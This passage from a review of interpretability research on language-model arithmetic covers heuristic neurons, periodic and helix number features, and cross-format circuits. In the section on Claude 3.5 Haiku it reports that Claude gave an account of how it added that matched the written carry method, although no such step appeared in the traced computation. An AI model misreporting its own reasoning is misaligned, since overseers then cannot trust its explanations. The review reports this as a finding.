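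| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 on division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 248 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Only 158 also has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it has the highest total.

The real neurons each add a vector to the running state, with a strength that depends on the problem, rather than eliminating candidates one after another. The order of the additions within a layer makes no difference. Candidates therefore differ in how much support they receive. If the "ends in 8" neurons failed to fire, ten of the numbers from 152 to 179 would tie for the most support, and the output of other neurons would have to break the tie.

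This resembles the way GPT-2's year circuit adds up partial preferences, but arithmetic requires more precision, because 226 − 68 has only one right answer, while dozens of later years can correctly complete a sentence about a war. Range rules narrow the answer to a set of nearby numbers, and the remainder and digit rules distinguish between them.

### What happens without the heuristic neurons

The labels describe when neurons fire. To test whether the neurons also cause correct answers, Nikankin and colleagues removed them in two experiments on problems the model had answered correctly.

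In the first, they took one rule at a time, such as "the first number is even", and set the activations of all its neurons to zero. They tested the model on 100 problems that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. (The starting figure is puzzling, since the researchers had selected only correct answers.)

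The researchers give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't fire on problems that satisfy their rule, so removing them doesn't affect the answers to those problems. Each problem also satisfies many rules, so the remaining neurons can still raise the right answer's score enough for the model to choose it.

The second experiment tested that explanation. For each problem, the researchers listed the rules it satisfied and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. For 226 − 68, these could include neurons for an even first number and neurons for results between 150 and 180. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the problem didn't satisfy. The effect was similar in all four models, though stronger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

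These experiments measure accuracy, so they avoid the problem with the logit ratio. They are the study's best evidence that the neurons matter and that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which problems.

However, the random neurons are a fairly weak control. A neuron whose rule doesn't fit a problem is likely to be barely active on it, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Part of the difference may therefore show only that active neurons matter more than inactive ones. A stricter control would remove neurons that are equally active on the problem but don't have a matching label.

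### Why the model still gets some problems wrong

Llama-3-8B answers about 95% of the problems correctly. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for its errors. The model might have too few heuristics for some problems, or it might have enough, but they support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The first explanation failed because the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average. To test the second, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by how much its vector favours the right answer, then added up the results. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because the neurons promote the right answer too weakly.

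A neuron can match a rule in general and still fail on a particular problem. For example, a neuron that activates for most even first numbers might not activate for 226, or it might activate but promote 158 only slightly. Counting the neurons that match the rule would not detect either failure.

But the difference was slight and the sample was small. The researchers also measured only the support for the right answer, and the model errs when another answer gets more support. For example, the same neurons could raise the right answer, 158, by the usual amount and raise 168 even more. Explaining a particular mistake would require checking whether the heuristics' total for the model's answer exceeds their total for the right one.

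### The heuristics during training

A model might first learn arithmetic in some other way and develop heuristics later. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

The share of neurons that already had their final label grew gradually during training. Heuristic neurons that also appeared in the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to the circuit's faithfulness. This figure comes from comparing, at each checkpoint, the circuit's faithfulness using all its current heuristic neurons with its faithfulness using only those that survived. Other heuristics existed during training, but they were less important and later faded.

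Finally, the researchers repeated the removal experiment at every checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero each time, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They concluded that the heuristics were the main source of correct answers throughout the period.

Pythia-6.9B was a practical choice because its developers had published its checkpoints, but it is a poor model for settling the question. Even the finished model answers only 43% of the problems correctly, and only 4% of the subtractions. It does best on division, at 75%, but half of all valid division problems have the answer 0. The study shows how heuristics develop in a model that never becomes good at arithmetic. A more capable model might replace some of its heuristics with a more general method during training, but the published experiments didn't follow Llama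 3 through its training.

The first 23,000 steps are also missing, because the model's arithmetic was too weak before then. This gap matters less, since any other mechanism that existed earlier evidently didn't produce many right answers.

### Separate rules or parts of a procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic by combining many memorized rules, rather than by using a robust algorithm or plain memorization. The strongest objection to ruling out a robust algorithm is that its parts could receive the same labels as memorized rules.

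In the written method for 226 − 68, the units step borrows a ten and computes 16 − 8 = 8. A neuron that carried out part of this step would fire for results that end in 8, and the matching procedure would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. The label describes which problems activate the neuron, but not how earlier layers computed the last digit or whether the neuron belongs to an organised set that covers all ten digits.

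*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be approximate, single-neuron parts of a digit-by-digit procedure. It reports evidence that Llama-3-8B processes the units, tens and hundreds in separate circuits. It also examines the 20 neurons per layer most strongly linked to each digit position, many of which show the kinds of pattern that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The paper calls this a small qualitative study with preliminary results, so it offers an alternative reading of the neurons but does not refute the original one. Nikankin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

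Other researchers explain addition through periodic patterns. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that GPT-J adds by combining helical representations of numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) sorted 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B into groups that each fire at regular intervals. Nikankin and colleagues had already discussed an earlier account of this kind. They accept that periodic features play a role, but regard them as only part of a mechanism that also includes other kinds of heuristic.

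The removal experiments don't show which of these views is correct. Removing the neurons that handle results ending in 8 would harm both a digit-by-digit procedure and a loose collection of rules. A better test would be to check whether the neurons for different digits are coordinated. In a procedure, they should cover every case evenly and keep working together on numbers the model has rarely seen. A collection of separately learned rules could have gaps wherever the training text provided few examples.

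The researchers acknowledge that their own ideas about arithmetic shaped the categories. People easily notice ranges, remainders and repeated digits on a grid, but may overlook patterns without a familiar name. Some of the unlabelled 9% may be heuristics of that kind.

They also warn that the conclusion may depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. The written methods that people learn work on one digit at a time, but Llama 3 receives 226 as a single token and has to produce 158 as a single token. To use such a method, it would have to recover the digits and then put them back together in one pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues note that Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into separate digits. Those models receive the digits directly and produce the answer one digit at a time, so their neurons could work quite differently.

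## Do models have a general method for addition?

According to the bag-of-heuristics account, a model adds two numbers with many rules that it learned separately. Several other studies instead describe a single method that handles every pair of numbers in the same way, and two groups have found models using parts of it in questions about months and in journal citations. However, most of the experiments supporting a single method used only a few wordings and small numbers.

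### Adding by turning a dial

The method depends on periodic features, which researchers also call Fourier features. A feature with period T represents a number n as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On a circle with period T, numbers that differ by T land on the same point. A circle with period 2 therefore records only whether a number is odd or even. One with period 10 records the last digit, and one with period 100 records the last two digits.

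Two numbers on a circle can be added without carrying, by adding their angles. For 27 + 58, on the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 sits at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 58 at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees. They total 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 97.2 and 208.8 degrees. They total 306 degrees, which is the position of 85.

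The larger circle would be enough only if the model could read it perfectly, because 84, 85 and 86 are each just 3.6 degrees from the next and a small error would change the answer. On the smaller circle, 4, 5 and 6 are 36 degrees apart. A model can use the larger circle to find roughly where the answer lies and the smaller one to find the exact number.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) first described this method in tiny transformers trained on modular addition, where totals start again from 0 at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named it the Clock and found that some small networks learn a different method, which they called the Pizza. Circles suit modular addition because its totals wrap around, so there was less reason to expect them in a general language model, which mostly deals with ordinary addition.

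### First signs in ordinary sums

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for these features in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93" and "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" It then solved 99.7% of new problems.

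The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each layer. Some outputs favoured numbers near the right answer, while others favoured every number with the right remainder, such as every even number when the answer was 108. To test both kinds of signal, the researchers removed either the long waves (periods above about 10) or the short ones from the layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

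| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs led to wrong answers that still ended in the right digit but were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention led to answers that were off by less than 6. The long waves evidently determine the answer's rough size, and the short waves determine its last digit.

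GPT-2-XL had learned these features from general text. When trained from scratch on the sums alone, the same network developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it a pre-trained model's number vectors and kept them fixed.

The study is a limited test of generality. The model was fine-tuned on all five wordings, and although the researchers found similar waves when they wrote the problems as "15,93+", they didn't move activations from one format to another.

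GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, which had not been fine-tuned on addition, also showed waves with much the same short periods when the prompt included four solved examples. Most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), as were all of GPT-4's. These errors are consistent with the circles, but a digit-by-digit method that sometimes failed to carry would also produce them.

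### A helix for each number

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They gave each model a single prompt wording that added text to the sum, because the bare sum had given much worse results. The prompt for GPT-J and Pythia was "Output ONLY a number. 27+58=", and Llama's had a line introducing a correct addition problem. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the problems correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

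The researchers propose that a model represents a number as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the running state at the number's token, and C is a matrix fitted to the model. The formula has nine terms, one for the line and two for each circle.

A model can have a curved pattern in its running state without using it. Hindupur and colleagues, for instance, found that Qwen compares numbers along single directions even though a curve is present. To test whether GPT-J uses its helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix formula's value for the original one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state. Using the nine directions along which the states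 vary most raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

Another experiment suggests why a model might need the circles. A line fits GPT-J's representations of two-digit numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when the researchers added numbers using their positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of the answers below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

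In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 build a new helix for the total, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the total reproduced the effect of the hidden state at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

The study doesn't explain how two helices become a third. Trigonometry offers a way to do it:

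cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Here a and b stand for the two angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use identities of this kind but could not isolate the calculation. This is a serious gap, because the method would be a clock only if the model adds the angles. A table that stored the right endpoint for each pair of last digits would produce the same circle without adding them.

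GPT-J's mistakes give some evidence against carrying. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If the model had forgotten to carry, the low answers should have come mainly from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant tendency of this kind. They also found that the model's final logits often rise and fall every ten numbers, so answers 10 away from the right one also get high logits.

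Llama, the most accurate of the three models, fits the account least well. The helix for the total had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method. They add that other work on Llama 3 found patterns in important addition neurons that they had not seen in GPT-J.

### Last digits in texts that are not sums

In *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced cross-layer transcoders, Anthropic researchers found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the total. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for totals near 92. The other path computes the last digit, with a feature for "6 plus 9" activating one for totals that end in 5. Together, the two results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

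When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the written method, including a carried 1. They found no such step in the traced computation.

The two paths resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. But the exact path has separate features for pairs of last digits, so it looks more like a lookup table than a dial. The tracing method may make these features look more separate than they are, as it may have done with GPT-2's year features.

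The same group then looked for the "6 plus 9" feature in ordinary text, and it turned up in many passages without a plus sign:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where a period that had started at minute 6 was about to end. Earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a sensible prediction.
- In a list of citations, it fired before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995.

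In the citation, the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than most tests on a second template. The researchers identified the feature on plain sums before looking at where else it fired, so they didn't write the new texts to resemble the old ones. The replacement also shows that the feature has the same function in the citation as in a sum. If Claude had memorized that volume 36 appeared in 1995, there would be no reason to expect changing a last-digit feature to produce 1998.

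Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but they also feed the multiplication that produces 27.

Still, the published replacement covers one feature in one citation. The other passages show where the feature fires, but not how often Claude adds without it. The researchers also don't know how Claude recognizes that a text calls for addition, or how it picks the numbers to add. These steps have to handle the full variety of ordinary text, so they may be much less general than the addition itself. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

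### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues found similar reuse in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of 12 and could in principle rotate August by six steps.

The best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a small part of the running state, just after MLP 18, that contains the result. They copied this part from sums such as "6+8=" into questions about months. Llama then named the month that matched the sum about as often as it answers similar month questions correctly. When they copied from a month question into a sum, Llama gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Totals of 9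 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

The experiment also shows that when Llama answered month questions wrongly, it had often added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. For these questions, such as twenty months after October, the copied state still gave the right total in 63% of cases.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) extends the month questions to totals of up to 96. Llama answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall. Fine-tuning sharpened its existing circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so blurred totals may also cause some of the errors.

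Feucht and colleagues traced most of the work in MLP 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The researchers repeated both tests on questions with new wordings:

| Question | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in MLP 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
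| Weekdays, original wording | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| "Today is…", what day will it be? | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| A deadline in some days | 41% | 22% | 41% |
| Months, original wording | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| A birthday in some months | 51% | 34% | 52% |
| A pregnant woman's due month | 19% | 13% | 27% |
| Hours, original wording | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| 24-hour time learned in the military | 86% | 48% | 79% |
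| A flight in some hours | 39% | 23% | 20% |

The 28 neurons matter for every wording. In five of the six new wordings (all but the flight question), removing them did more harm than removing all the other neurons in the MLP. But a shared mechanism doesn't make the model reliable. Llama's accuracy on months falls from 81% to 19% when the question is about a due date, even though the numbers are of the same kind. Something before or after the addition must be failing, but the study doesn't trace what.

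The results for weekdays are less clear. Totals copied from weekday questions into sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were number 5. A separate steering experiment worked best when the researchers treated Saturday as 0. They adjusted the numbering to fit and admit that they don't understand it. This makes the copying evidence weaker for weekdays than for months, though the evidence from removing neurons doesn't depend on any numbering.

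All the questions are also about a later time. The study includes none about which month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September.

### Are the heuristics and the circles the same thing?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. They object that Zhou and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on arithmetic.

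Some of this disagreement comes from looking at the same neurons in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is a wave with period 10 that peaks when the total n ends in 8:

activation = cos(2π(n − 8)/10)

The wave equals 1 for totals that end in 8, about 0.81 for those that end in 7 or 9, and −1 for those that end in 3. This neuron is most active on exactly the problems whose result ends in 8, so the procedure that assigned the heuristic labels would match it perfectly to the rule "the result ends in 8". That label would be correct but would leave out the strong response to 7 and 9, so a neuron that follows a smooth wave would get the same label as one that responds only to results ending in 8.

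The 28 neurons in Llama include examples that look like heuristics individually but represent the answer as a group. On questions about hours, neuron 8887 multiplies two signals. One is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. This resembles a modulo heuristic, but the neuron belongs to a group with period 5 whose combined output points to the right place on the circle. When the question was what time it is four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed to roughly the position of 22 on their own circles.

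Separately learned rules would not have to fit together so neatly. The multiplication may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find, since their identity requires multiplying a feature of one number by a feature of the other. The evidence is incomplete, though, because about 17 of the 28 neurons keep the two inputs apart in this way on questions about hours, but none do on plain sums.

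Range heuristics are harder to explain as waves. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so it can't pick out results between 150 and 180 by itself. The model would have to combine it with other waves or with the straight line in the helix. A rule such as "both numbers are the same" doesn't correspond to any single circle either. Nikankin and colleagues seem right that circles are not the whole mechanism, at least in Llama.

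The gap may be smaller than it looks. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in MLP 18, most of the extra errors came from sums of two large numbers. They suspect that their selection missed neurons with long periods. Over a limited range of numbers, such a neuron's activation might rise and fall only once or twice, so it could be mistaken for a range heuristic.

Researchers could test this by fitting waves to the 3,200 addition neurons behind the bag-of-heuristics account and measuring how much of their activity the waves leave unexplained. They could then replace the neurons' real activations with the fitted waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this in GPT-J, using formulas that combined the circles with straight-line terms. The formulas preserved about 75% of the performance that the same neurons gave with their real activations. Nobody appears to have done it for the heuristic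 neurons in Llama, where the two accounts differ most.

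## Do the same neurons work when a problem is written in words or code?

Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons Llama-3.1-8B relies on for plain sums also help it answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Two studies from 2026 changed only the format of arithmetic problems, and their results seem to conflict. In the September study, models did far worse when number words replaced digits, and mostly different neurons mattered for the two formats. In the July study, a single set of neurons accounted for much of the computation in equations, word problems and Python code.

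### Sums in digits and in number words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats. The formats were numerals ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and a solved example in the same format preceded it. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

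| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

To find each circuit, the researchers used attribution patching. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every neuron, which would take far too long in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

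score = (a(x) − a(x′)) × g

Here x is the original prompt and x′ is the same prompt with every plus and minus swapped, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. The neuron's activations on the two prompts are a(x) and a(x′). The gradient g estimates how much a small increase in activation would shift the model towards the answer it gave to the original prompt. The researchers used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because in formats where a model usually fails, a score based on the right answer would pick out neurons that could produce that answer instead of the ones the model uses.

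For each format, the researchers scored the MLP neurons of every layer at the last prompt position and called the top 1% the circuit. A neuron that fires equally for 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 scores zero, so these circuits leave out neurons that respond to the numbers but not the operation.

The overlaps are Jaccard values, which can make the sharing look smaller than it is. For two sets of equal size with overlap J, the share of each set found in the other is 2J / (1 + J). An overlap of 0.145 therefore means that about a quarter of the English circuit is also in the numeric circuit. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share only about 1% of their members, for a Jaccard overlap near 0.005. The English and numeric circuits share far more neurons than chance would produce, but about three quarters of each circuit is different.

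Even within one format, two circuits are unlikely to overlap perfectly (a score of 1), because each depends partly on the sample of problems used to find it. De Varda and colleagues don't report the overlap between circuits from separate samples of numeric problems, so it is hard to tell how far 0.145 falls below a realistic maximum.

### Which problems use the numeric circuit

The researchers also tried to predict which individual problems a model would solve. For each problem in words, they added up the attribution scores of all the neurons in the numeric circuit. Correctly solved problems had significantly higher totals in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Models almost never solved problems with low totals, and they did better but still often failed on those with high totals.

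Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers repeated the test by patching the neurons directly. They ran the prompt with the swapped signs and replaced the values of the numeric circuit's neurons with those from the original prompt in the same language. This tended to restore the original answer more strongly on problems the model could solve. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and it was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

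A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about the next token predicted correctness about as well as circuit activation did in English, and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Problem difficulty may also explain some of the correlation, since a sum of two short numbers could both activate the circuit more strongly and be easier to solve. The published controls don't include problem length.

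In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues selected problems so that the model answered 80% correctly in each format. A circuit from any of the four formats predicted correctness in each of the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. They would expect this if all the formats used a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees. A circuit built only from numeric problems that the model got wrong had almost no predictive power, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. This circuit may have been noisier because it came from 400 problems instead of 1,600.

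### A shared core in equations, word problems and Python

Naganna and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. In each format, they used attribution patching to shortlist neurons and activation patching to check them. They then looked for neurons that were important in all three formats. They searched only the MLPs in later layers, at the last position, using prompts that the model answered correctly.

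The researchers tested the shared neurons in two ways. In the keep-only test, they set all the other neurons in these MLPs to their average values. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, or about 0.7% to 3.5% of the layer, came close to the full model's score. The scores for multiplication and division rose more gradually as more neurons were kept. In the knockout test, removing only the shared neurons made the score fall rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

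These results suggest that the late neurons matter in every format, although the score is the logit ratio, which can stay high when the top answer is wrong. Both tests also left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. They show that the same late neurons can use the information they receive in each format, but the model could be gathering that information differently in each one.

The neurons' heuristic labels matched exactly across the three formats in 30.6% of cases on average, with 53.9% for addition and between 20.1% and 24.8% for the other operations. When the researchers shuffled the labels for addition, only 5.2% matched, so the agreement is much better than chance. Exact matching is strict, because a neuron can have several labels and a single extra one breaks the match. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.75.

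In Llama-3-8B, the study labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 424 of the 768 for division, so the heuristics describe little more than half of the shared division circuit. The study's claim that nearly all the neurons receive a label in every format seems to apply only to those with at least one label.

### Repairing a wrong answer

Equations were not the easiest format in this study. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplications each model got right.

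| Model | Equations | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

A bare equation gives the model little context, which may be part of the reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark also got much worse results from bare sums than from sums with a short introduction.

Naganna and colleagues used these gaps to test whether failures come from a different circuit. They took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as an equation. They reran the equation, replacing the shared neurons' activations with those from the successful run (the donor). For addition and subtraction, replacing about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers. For multiplication, the repair worked in 80% to 85% of cases. For division, it worked in about 90%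 of cases when the donor was a word problem. When the donor was code, the results were less consistent and got worse as the researchers replaced more neurons. They suspect that the larger sets included neurons whose activity is specific to code.

They conclude that failures mostly come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit. The high repair percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the activations from the successful run may already contain the answer.

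Suppose a model solves 12 × 7 in Python but not as an equation. Near the end of the Python run, some active neurons make numbers from 80 to 90 more likely, and others make numbers ending in 4 more likely. Copying these activations into the equation run would make 84 more likely there too. The model could then answer 84 even if it had no way to work out from the equation which neurons should fire.

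This is a serious concern because Naganna and colleagues replaced neurons in late layers at the last position. In Llama-3-8B, they could read the right answer there with probes more than half the time by layer 19, whatever the format. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also describes the last position as where this model writes the result of an addition. An earlier control experiment by Stolfo and colleagues suggested that late MLPs in GPT-J mainly hold the result.

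### What different donors can show

When Naganna and colleagues replaced random neurons instead of the shared ones, they corrected almost no answers, which shows that the choice of neurons matters. But random neurons usually contribute little to the answer, so replacing them would correct few answers whether the shared neurons perform a calculation or only carry its result.

A mismatched donor, which solves a different problem, can test whether a transplant might help only by supplying a general signal to multiply. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes such a control for attention heads, in which the donor prompt follows the same rule but contains different tokens. If the transplant still helps, the heads must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. In the multiplication example, the mismatched donor could be a run that solved 15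 × 9. If this donor didn't help the model reach 84, the successful transplant must have supplied something specific to 12 × 7, but that could still be the answer itself.

A more useful control is a donor with the same answer but a different calculation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes this control as essential for transfer tests. For 12 × 7, the donor could be 80 + 4 in Python. If this donor repaired the equation as often as the Python version of 12 × 7 did, the answer alone could explain the repair.

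Researchers can also choose a donor problem for which the two explanations predict different answers. They could take a signal for the second number from 15 × 9 and insert it into 12 × 7. The model would answer 108 (12 × 9) if it used the new number in its own calculation, and 135 if it received a finished answer. The signal would have to come from an earlier stage than the neurons that produce the result.

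*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) shows how much this choice of donor can matter, in experiments outside arithmetic. When the donor's answer was also the expected answer, the model gave it in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, which fitted both explanations equally well. When the explanations predicted different answers, the paper's main models copied the donor's answer in only 12 of 1,994 cases and combined the donor's information with their own in 1,969. So a transplant doesn't always carry over a finished answer, and a test can't show whether it did if the donor's answer is also the expected one.

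This objection applies less to Feucht and colleagues' transfer from sums to months, because the donor prompt's answer was a number, such as 14, which Llama still had to convert to February.

The repairs in Naganna and colleagues' study show that nothing after the shared neurons prevents the model from answering these equations correctly, so the original failure must arise at those neurons or earlier. For example, the neurons might receive the wrong numbers, or only a weak signal that the problem calls for multiplication. Either fault could come from components that the model uses only for equations.

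### How the numbers reach the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied this earlier part of the process. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and removed as much movement of information between positions as they could without reducing its accuracy. The part of the model that remained works in three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no position receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers enforce this by replacing each position's state with its average over prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere.
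2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position can read from all the others.
3. From layer 17 on, the last position finishes the calculation alone. (It can still attend to the marker at the start of the text, which models seem to need.)

This reduced model answered 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model got right. The researchers could remove 59 of its 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 and keep 95.5% accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified heads 16.21 and 15.13, which attend to the first and second numbers, on sums of two numbers.

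Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the reduced model on other ways of asking for a sum or a difference. The table gives the share of problems solved by the full model that the reduced model also solved.

| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
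| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

(The prompts for subtraction have matching wordings, such as "The difference of A and B is".)

The full model solved at least 99% of the problems in every wording except the equations, so the word problems and programs weren't too hard for it. The numbers were also written as digits in every prompt. The collapse must therefore come from the restrictions on how information moves.

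Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that word problems and code need additional components for understanding language or programs. That may be true, but the averages in the first stage should preserve whatever all prompts with the same wording share, including the fact that they call for addition. The averages do remove information about particular numbers that has already moved to another position. In a program that sets `a = 12` and later prints `a + b`, for example, the model might normally attach the value 12 to the second `a` in an early layer, which the reduced model can't do. In a word problem, the model might similarly gather information about each number at the end of a sentence.

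Word problems and programs may also need only slightly more communication. The test used the layers that had worked for three-number sums, and Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed seven or eight layers of transfer even for equations. The test included only one word problem and one program for each operation, so it can't show whether all word problems and programs cause the same difficulty.

This failure is compatible with the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues found. Their keep-only test left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so the model could collect the numbers differently for each format before the late neurons used them.

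### Rewordings that keep the numbers easy to find

The wider circuit seems to carry over well when a problem is reworded as a simple question that still contains the two numbers. Rai and colleagues tested five pairs of addition prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with the numbers written as digits. One pair compared sums of two and three numbers, and another compared "10 + 50 =" with "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". The other three pairs compared different wordings of that question, including one that asked for the sum and one that asked how much 20 plus 40 is.

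Three of these pairs transferred both ways and two only one way, but no circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the one found on the target prompts. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure when the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts, which was only 0.013 to 0.031 for arithmetic. The equation circuit did slightly better on the question than the question's own circuit, with a faithfulness of 1.00 compared with 0.97.

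The circuits' connections were less similar than these scores might suggest. The overlap was 0.35 between the equation and the question, and 0.51 to 0.56 among the three questions. Random circuits of the same size would overlap by 0.026, while circuits from separate halves of the same data overlapped by 0.58. Since circuits with an overlap of 0.35 still transferred almost completely, the low overlaps de Varda and colleagues found don't by themselves show that number words require different arithmetic.

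### Why the two studies can both be right

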